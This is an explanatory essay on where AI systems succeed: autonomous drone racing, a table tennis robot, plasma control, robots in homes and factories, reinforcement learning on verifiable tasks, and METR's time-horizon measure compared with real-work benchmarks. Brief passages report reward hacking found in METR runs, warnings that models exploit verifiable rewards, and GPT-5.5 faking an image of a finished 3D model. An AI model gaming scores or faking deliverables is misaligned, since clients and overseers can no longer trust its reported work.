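The drone found its position by detecting the corners of gates of known size and location. This worked even on a run when electrical interference spoiled half of the camera images. In sharp turns, however, vibration and acceleration exceeded the motion sensor's range, and the position estimate went badly wrong. After two crashes, the team changed the software so that, when this happened, it replaced the sensor's readings with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. The next three flights with that network succeeded.

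Delft's fastest official time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds, and the best by a human pilot after the quarter-finals was 19.14. However, Delft's opponents recorded no finishing time in the quarter-final or the semi-final, and neither side recorded one in the final. Two other AI teams failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots, so Delft's win doesn't show that autonomous drones in general had overtaken people. Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached 43 km/h in the time trial, less than half of Delft's top speed.

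A human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship in January 2026, beating a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four. The autonomous drones had become very fast. *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (Bernama, 2026) gives best laps of 12.03 seconds for TII and 12.83 seconds for Delft's laboratory. But *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to make a mistake. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

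Human pilots can often fly on after a crash if the drone still works, an advantage that lap times don't show. They can also slow down to avoid crashing when they have a clear lead, whereas Swift pushed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Turbulence from nearby drones and changes in lighting can also disrupt an autonomous system. When four autonomous drones raced together in Abu Dhabi in 2026, only one completed the track. Delft's drone couldn't detect other drones, and in the equivalent race in 2025 it flew into one.

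### Ace at the table

Table tennis adds an opponent who is trying to make the machine fail. In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, all with more than ten years of intensive training, and two professionals from Japan's national league. Licensed umpires applied the official rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, without needing a two-point lead. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both against the professionals, winning one of the seven games.

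Dürr and colleagues conclude that Ace won points by returning the ball consistently. It returned more than 75% of shots with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 70 turns per second. Its fastest return left the racket at 16.4 metres per second, compared with 25.9 for the people it played. The human players' winning shots were faster than their other returns, but Ace's were not. Ace also won 16 points on serves that the elite players failed to return, while they won eight that way.

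Sony's engineers then gave Ace stronger motors and a larger network, reduced its delay in detecting the ball, and trained it on shots from earlier matches. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. The professionals included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power might break through its defence.

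The results fit her assessment reasonably well. Ace lost only one of its matches against the four women, but against three men it won a third, half and none of its matches. The man it never beat, Ono, had a best world ranking of 296th. The sample is small, and the matches against four of the eight players were internal assessments without external umpires.

Every opponent was also playing Ace for the first time. Hirano said that she normally reads an opponent's emotions and expectations but couldn't do this with a robot. A professional who studied Ace for a month might find weaknesses that don't show up in one afternoon. Sony's engineers would presumably respond by retraining it, since its rally network doesn't learn during a match. The results show that Ace can beat professionals who are new to it, but not how it would do over a season against prepared players.

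### Holding a plasma in place

The same method works on machines that no person could control by hand. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms, in the hope of producing energy by nuclear fusion. The plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so software has to adjust the magnets continually. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in a simulator and then used it to run a Swiss research tokamak. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once.

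Here the learned controller was compared with conventional control software, which engineers had to design and tune for each new plasma shape. With the learned controller, researchers could instead specify the shape they wanted, and the controller learned in training which voltages would produce it. Each experiment lasted at most about three seconds, and the conventional controller started the plasma before the learned one took over. In October 2025 Google DeepMind, which had worked on the Swiss experiments, announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop AI control for SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction.

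### What people do for the machine

People must prepare the surroundings before any of these controllers can act. Ace depends on cameras mounted around a whole court, and for safety its opponents had to stay out of the robot's half. The builders of Delft's drone gave it a map of the gates, and its vision software relies on the gates being rectangular. Human pilots can adapt to gates of another shape without training.

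People also choose much of what the machine does. For the 2025 matches, software generated Ace's serves in simulation, but expert players tested them on the real robot and kept only the difficult ones. Sony's team used different combinations of policies from game to game. In Abu Dhabi, Ferede and his colleagues retuned their network between runs. After a crash or repair, they flew the drone around the track with one of the safer networks, then used the recorded images to correct for any shift in the camera's angle.

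The controllers work over very short periods. Delft's drone finished a full race in about 17 seconds. Ace's rally policy handles one shot at a time and doesn't need any memory of the previous game to decide where to send the ball next. If something breaks, a person repairs it and starts the next attempt. A human competitor does all of this, with some help from a coach, and also travels to the hall, notices changes in the lighting and decides whether to enter.

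### Robots with more than one job

Dürr and colleagues suggest that techniques like theirs could help robots in factories and services. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, calls Ace a significant step towards AI that can operate in fast, uncertain environments. Such techniques could plausibly help where a job requires quick reactions, such as catching a part that slips. But much household work isn't fast, and a robot folding a towel gains little from a latency of 20 milliseconds. It needs to recognise the towel in a heap of washing, pick it up by a useful edge and notice when a fold has gone wrong.

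Robots had made a modest start on such work by late 2025. The BEHAVIOR Challenge that year tested software on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulator, many of which required a robot to move between rooms and use both arms. The winning entry, by Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The same kind of software that wins races in simulation and then in a hall failed at most steps of ordinary chores. These results may not carry over to real homes, and the field moves quickly, so the best systems now probably score higher.

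Robots did better in factories, where the work was narrower. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. Its targets were to place more than 99% of the parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. At 99% accuracy, 900 of 90,000 parts would still be misplaced, which a factory can tolerate only if someone or something catches the errors. The robots also repeated one job at a fixed station, so the results are stronger evidence that they can work for long periods than that they can handle varied tasks.

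Companies have relied on people to help home robots with tasks the robots can't do alone. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have a remote employee guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned, watching through its cameras with the owner's permission. This would let NEO attempt a much wider range of chores than its own software could manage, but the employee would be choosing the robot's actions during those chores.

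## What do the tasks that machines win have in common?

Machines that do well at tasks as different as reading mammograms, forecasting storms and returning table tennis balls learned under similar conditions. Their developers had plenty of examples, or a simulator that could generate them, and a clear score that a program could calculate. Feedback came quickly, and failed attempts had few consequences. The rules stayed the same from one attempt to the next, and each attempt had a definite end.

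Few human jobs meet all six conditions. The board game Go does, while opening a restaurant meets almost none of them.

| Condition | Go | Opening a restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful examples or a simulator | As many games as the developer can pay for | A few openings in a career |
| Clear score | Win or loss | Profit, but also reputation and staff who stay |
| Quick feedback | At the end of the game | After months or years |
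| Cheap failure | A little electricity | The owner's savings |
| Stable rules | Fixed | Rents, tastes and competitors change |
| Definite end | Yes | Only if it closes |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), asks whether a machine can practise the task, meaning that it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He points out that AI has already solved most benchmarks. But he notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to score, so their success is weak evidence about how AI does on work that is hard to check.

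Feedback only has to be quick during training. It takes ten days to find out whether a ten-day weather forecast was right, but a model training on the weather of 1979 can be checked at once because the outcome is already on record. Records are less useful for learning to make decisions. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so any forecast can be compared with what happened, but a decision affects the outcome, and the record shows only the result of the choice that was made. The records of a restaurant that opened on one street, for example, don't show how it would have done on another.

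### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on search. Because the rules of chess are fixed, it could calculate exactly where each sequence of moves would lead. It then rated the resulting positions with formulas that its engineers had largely designed by hand. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) recalls that it used 480 custom chips and still won narrowly, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Stockfish, a free program that combines search with a neural network for rating positions, now plays far better on a laptop.

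Go offers far more possible moves per turn than chess, and nobody had written good formulas for judging its positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then from **self-play**, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Its successors began with random moves and used self-play alone. The opponent in self-play improves as fast as the learner, so the games stay close. A beginner who played only champions would lose every time and learn very little about which moves were better.

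Self-play in Go has no reality gap because the simulated game is the same as the real one. Ace, the table tennis robot, couldn't learn whole matches this way because its simulator had no realistic human opponent. A program could practise running restaurants against copies of itself in a simulated town, but it would learn what the simulated customers like, which may differ from what real customers like.

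### One score for many actions

Suppose a Go program loses after making 100 moves. It knows that it lost but not which moves were to blame. Researchers call this problem **credit assignment**. The standard approach in reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, a sum known as the return:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

Here *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives one step after time *t*, *r*ₜ₊₂ the reward a step later, and so on until the attempt, or episode, ends. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward is one point at the end and γ is 0.99, an action taken ten steps before the final action has a return of 0.90. At a hundred steps the return is 0.37, and at a thousand it is 0.00004. The opening decisions of a long task get almost no credit, even if they determined the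 result.

Setting γ to 1 removes the fading, but every action then gets the same credit. GRPO, a common method for training language models, similarly gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The model attempts one problem several times, and the method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every token in the two successes gets a credit of +0.75 and every token in the six failures gets −0.25. Good steps in a failed attempt get the same negative credit as the mistake that caused the failure. Over many attempts this should even out, since good steps appear more often in successes.

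When episodes are long, it takes more practice to tell whether a particular decision helped. Suppose, as a simple model, that a score depends equally on *n* independent decisions. Each decision then explains only 1/*n* of the variation in the score, and the number of attempts needed to detect its effect grows in proportion to *n*. A task with 1,000 decisions therefore takes 100 times as many attempts as a task with 10, and each attempt is 100 times as long, so it takes 10,000 times as much practice in all.

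Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviewed 69 papers on credit assignment and warns that no single multiplier relates noise to length in real tasks. In one set-up cited in the review, coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Much of such an attempt is routine, but a few choices, such as how to look for a bug, can decide the outcome. Zhang adds that a bad result may not mean a bad decision, because an agent that called the wrong tool may have made the best choice given what it could see.

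### How much can one attempt teach?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, approached the problem through information theory in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average information per attempt is

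*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%, because a model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) uses the same formula to explain why self-play has worked so well. Evenly matched games keep the pass rate near 50%.

Length makes a large difference to the rate of learning. The hours in this table are running time.

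| Length of attempt | Pass rate | Most information per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 60 bits |
| 1 minute | 1% | 4.8 bits |
| 10 hours | 50% | 0.1 bits |
| 10 hours | 1% | 0.008 bits |

A laboratory can run thousands of ten-hour attempts in parallel, which yields more bits per calendar day but not per hour of computing. At equal pass rates, a one-minute task still yields 600 times as many bits per hour of computing as a ten-hour task.

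Ord made a similar comparison with ordinary language-model training, where predicting the next token provides up to 16 bits per token early on and perhaps 3 later. An agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a pass or fail receives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that if a project takes a month, learning one bit per month would be a slow way to make progress.

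He suspected that the drawback would be narrowness. Reinforcement learning can make a system far better than people at one task, but DeepMind found that training a system on one Atari video game usually made it harder for that system to learn another. DeepMind also had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

In a follow-up, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing on each answer. He thought the gains that reinforcement learning could deliver with little computing were nearly exhausted. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that data on this kind of scaling are limited. In his first essay, Ord reported that OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a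 person about an hour and a half, and some models now finish tasks that take a person a week. Companies publish too little about their training to show how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, but progress on long software tasks clearly didn't stall.

### Getting more from each attempt

Ord stressed that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. The AI researcher Beren (2026) uses the second point to reply to him in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, arguing that most of the information in next-token prediction concerns wording irrelevant to finishing a task, whereas a pass-or-fail result is entirely about whether the task was finished.

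An experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, supports him. They took a model with about 7 billion weights that solved 76% of a set of school maths problems, and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 added numbers, which fit in 26 bytes. Its score rose to 91%. When they trained the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions, the score reached only 83%. Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Beren accepts this limit on reinforcement learning, which he says works on language models because they start out close to the target. It could not teach them language from scratch. Its success on month-long work therefore depends on how much of that work a model can nearly do already.

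Developers can also give **partial credit**. On a coding task with 20 tests, a score based on how many passed carries up to 4.4 bits instead of one. Go programs get much more. A reader commented on Dwarkesh Patel's site that AlphaGo learned to copy the choices it reached after a long search, which gave it hundreds of bits per game. This description best fits the later self-play versions. The method works because a Go program can try a move, follow the consequences and take the move back, which a restaurant owner can't do with a lease.

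When a task offers no intermediate score, a **learned judge** can estimate one, as Ace's critic did. Some language-model critics have access to the correct answer during training, though the agent doesn't. Zhang describes another method in which programs score the steps they can check and a language model scores the rest. Its developers reported that combining the two kinds of score worked better than using either alone. But a judge may be wrong. For example, the value of a web search depends on what it returns, and perhaps on what the agent does with the results an hour later.

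*Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent write summaries as it works, citing the turns it identifies as critical. Training then adjusts the credit for those turns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. This outperformed the best rival methods on difficult search and research tasks. The method still needs a score for the final result, because it distributes credit among the steps but does not judge whether the attempt succeeded.

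Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones, so that a model needs fewer long attempts. *h1* (2025) joined school maths problems into chains and trained a model on short chains before longer ones. The model also improved on harder competition problems that weren't chained together. *KLong* (Sung, Zhang and Hooi, 2026) used research papers, and marking schemes drawn up for them, to train an agent in stages with increasing time limits. The agent also improved at software repairs and machine-learning contests. However, it had first imitated long attempts by a stronger model, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

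### Why coding and mathematics moved ahead

Before about 2024, companies used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to make their answers more agreeable to people. Human raters compared answers, and a second network learned to predict which they would prefer. That network then supplied the reward, so any mistakes it had learned affected the reward too. Training on **verifiable rewards** replaces the second network with a program that compares a maths answer with the answer key, runs tests on code, or checks each step of a formal proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes wins and losses in games among verifiable rewards. A coding exercise is a little like a game of Go because the model can attempt it thousands of times, get a score within seconds, and fail without breaking anything.

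This is a large part of why models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while progressing more slowly elsewhere. Models had also already been trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, and Ord points out that companies chose to spend the extra training on these subjects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model may exploit a reward even when a program can verify it, so a passed test can be misleading.

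Software also shows how models perform on qualities that aren't scored. Patel asks how models can be world-class at coding competitions and still leave foreseeable bugs and messy code throughout a project. He suggests that training rewards quickly matching a problem to a familiar method as much as it rewards careful thought. A simpler explanation is that tests measure whether code works today, while messy code causes problems months later, when somebody has to change it.

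Companies are trying to extend this training to other work. Dwarkesh, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), reports that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes, and that a model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. A lawyer can write a good marking scheme for a contract, but it will reward what the lawyer can recognise on reading the contract, which may not include how well it holds up in a dispute five years later.

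### Length or feedback?

Long tasks tend to have slow and unclear feedback, so it is easy to blame length for failures that have more to do with feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists length and feedback as separate limitations, and notes that the results of a strategic decision can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace back to it.

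Recent results suggest that feedback matters more than task length. Models finish week-long software tasks but failed to design a useful evaluation for METR, and no program can score how useful an evaluation is. This is only one comparison, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) offers much broader evidence. Experienced workers graded the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 workplace tasks, most of them open-ended, and judged that a manager would accept 60% of the responses without edits. That rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take ten times as long, and in roughly half of the job families length made no detectable difference. Length may matter more than these results suggest, because the workers gave only rough estimates of how long tasks take, and errors in those estimates would hide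 part of its effect.

The same study seems to conflict with the feedback explanation, because models did fairly well on work that has no answer key. But the graders could judge each response as soon as they had read it. The study therefore covers tasks with unclear scores much better than tasks with delayed scores, and it didn't test how models handle the consequences of their own earlier decisions. Poor feedback also can't fully explain why models have a far shorter time horizon for operating a computer by sight than for software work. A program can often check the result of such tasks, for example by looking for the right file in the right folder.

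Slow or unclear feedback may explain more of the lag than task length does. This would look wrong if agents had plenty of practice on month-long tasks with reliable automatic scores and still failed far more often than on week-long ones. It would also look wrong if models trained mainly on code and mathematics became just as good at choosing which research to fund or which products to develop, where results take years. The most direct test would use tasks that take people equally long and differ only in how soon and how clearly the result appears. If success rates hardly differed between them, feedback would not be the main obstacle.

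## How long a task can an AI agent complete by itself?

By November 2026, the best agents could finish self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. But when OpenAI's researchers gave agents real assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed fewer than half without help. In a July comparison, the best agent produced acceptable work on about one in six paid freelance projects. These results can all be right because they cover different kinds of work and define success differently.

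### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. For most tasks, METR times contractors who work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. If two contractors succeed, one in four hours and the other in nine, the length is the square root of 4 × 9, or six hours.

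METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions. After trying the agent on a small practice set, METR runs it six times on every test task. Reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores if they find reward hacking, where an agent earns the score without doing the work. Testing one model usually takes at least a week or two.

The results are a scatter of successes and failures at different lengths. METR summarises them with a logistic curve, which can be written as

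*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human-equivalent length of a task and *S*(*t*) is the agent's predicted chance of completing it. The number *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, but the formula doesn't explain why it falls.

Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1. For a ten-hour task, *t*/*h* is 0.25 and the predicted success rate is 1/1.25, or 80%, so the 80% horizon is ten hours. The horizon shortens quickly as the required success rate rises.

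| Required success rate | Longest task (*h* = 40 hours, *b* = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
| 95% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |

The 80% horizon also depends on the steepness, *b*. With the same 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be 20 hours if *b* were 2 and only two and a half hours if *b* were 0.5. Epoch AI noted that the best system in METR's 2025 results had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures correspond to a *b* of 1.

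METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. If one task in fifty has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those tasks far more than the 50% figure suggests.

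An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day's work in every job. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and they are much tidier than most work because the instructions are complete and a program can usually score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

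A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but it is a poor standard for putting them to work, because employers would soon dismiss someone who failed half of all hour-long assignments. Epoch AI points out that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of their attempts at hour-long tasks. However, some lacked the right expertise, and others got bored or were interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

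### The horizon in 2026

By the start of the year, METR was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to about twelve.

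Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about twelve hours in February, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to her post. The curve's position depends on where successes give way to failures, so when an agent fails at so few tasks, a different result on two or three of them can move the horizon by many hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

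The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer and more open-ended tasks, put the best models' horizon at about a working week. Faisal reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would make it ten times as long in a year. Forecasts for next year depend heavily on the exact rate, since doubling every two months would make the horizon 64 times as long, and doubling every five months only about five times as long.

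The update doesn't clearly show that progress has sped up again. METR first estimated that the length of task agents can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new estimate, about 110 days, is between the two January figures.

Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, though it may have timed only a few attempts and excludes those that failed. If someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. Counting such attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the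 usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would also distort the trend. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

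Long tasks are also expensive to design and run in large numbers. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten working days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a test shows in detail how a model handles a research problem, but five tasks are too few to fit a reliable curve.

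### What happens to the work that researchers delegate?

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its coding agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

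The type of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of assignments to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But given the success rates, an agent that sometimes finishes several days' work may still need help with most tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

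METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons. If the midpoints of the two bands are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either band, so only the general pattern deserves much weight.

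Google's model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon gives comparable figures for work inside the company. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam used them to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes, and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI.

### Paid projects and office work

The **Remote Labor Index** tests agents on entire projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released it in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total. They include architectural drawings, animated videos, audio production and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was higher, at 28.9 hours, because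 a few projects were very long.

Each agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Newer models have come out since, so the best current score is probably higher.

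Some of the gain came from the scaffold. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The comparison between models was also uneven. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, partly because Fable 5 costs more to run. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects. Even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

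CAIS also tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge, which rated GPT-5.5 at nearly three times its true score. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, and a reviewer could discover the fake only by opening the 3D model.

Longer projects were not noticeably harder for the agents, although a time horizon assumes that difficulty increases with length. Difficulty probably depended more on the kind of work. An agent that handles spreadsheets well but can't see that an animation looks wrong could finish a 20-hour data analysis and fail a two-hour animation. A single time horizon would mean little for such a mix of jobs.

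Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the ordinary tools, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average.

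The 65% score doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks, since a chart with accurate data, clear labels and a misleading title might meet most of its criteria and still be unfit to publish. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one research group, but people there really do these tasks.

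### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly self-contained software and research tasks | Usually an automatic score | Horizon of about a working week |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Researchers' assignments of 2–4 hours | No human intervention | 46% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it | 16.1% |
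| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Tasks from its own office | Meets the standard for an employee | No model did |

Each of METR's tasks has clear instructions and a definite goal, whereas a real assignment may be vague or change halfway through. METR's original paper listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier than a test, such as an environment that changes during the task and results that a program can't fully score. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

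Agents at work also lack context. METR tries to put everything a newcomer needs into the task, so the agent and the contractor start with the same information. At OpenAI, an agent might repeat an approach that the team abandoned last month because nobody wrote down why it failed. The researcher then has to step in, and the assignment counts as one the agent couldn't complete alone, even if the correction took only a sentence. Better notes would prevent some of these failures without any improvement in the model.

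Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which can raise or lower an agent's measured success rate. They may keep the tasks they expect it to fail, which makes its rate higher than it would be across all their work. But as agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks, which lowers the rate. For example, if an agent finished five of ten routine tasks in March, then nine of the same ten and three of ten harder ones in October, its overall rate would rise only from 50% to 60%, even though its rate on the routine tasks rose from 50% to 90%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone.

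### Are the charts wrong?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have mistaken benchmark results for a measure of real work. Like Jason Wei, he points out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to score. He credits METR with trying to close the gap between benchmarks and real work, and mainly criticises people who extend its curve and expect agents to complete years of human work by 2027.

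He compared the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons each company's models would be expected to reach on METR's tasks. He estimated the expected horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They were 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. When he instead used the best model available on 1 September, with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios were 133 and 177. He also found that OpenAI's real horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied.

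The first of Naam's three objections to his own argument is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. Converting one benchmark into another adds error, but that probably doesn't explain a 33-fold gap. His figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models on METR's tasks. This is close to METR's own result of about a working week at 50%, which would give around ten hours at 80% if *b* is 1.

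Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also criticises the company for making METR redact the most important evidence from a report on its internal research. Better results at Anthropic would matter for a forecast of the whole field, but they wouldn't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse on real assignments than their own benchmark scores suggest.

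The third objection is that some real assignments are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to analyze data that turn out to be missing, or to fix a fault that lies in somebody else's system. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible and that the agent's success rate on the rest follows the earlier curve, with *h* at 40 hours and *b* at 1. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones, which shortens its 80% horizon from ten hours to two and a half. If more than 20% were impossible, even an agent that completed every possible task would have no 80% horizon.

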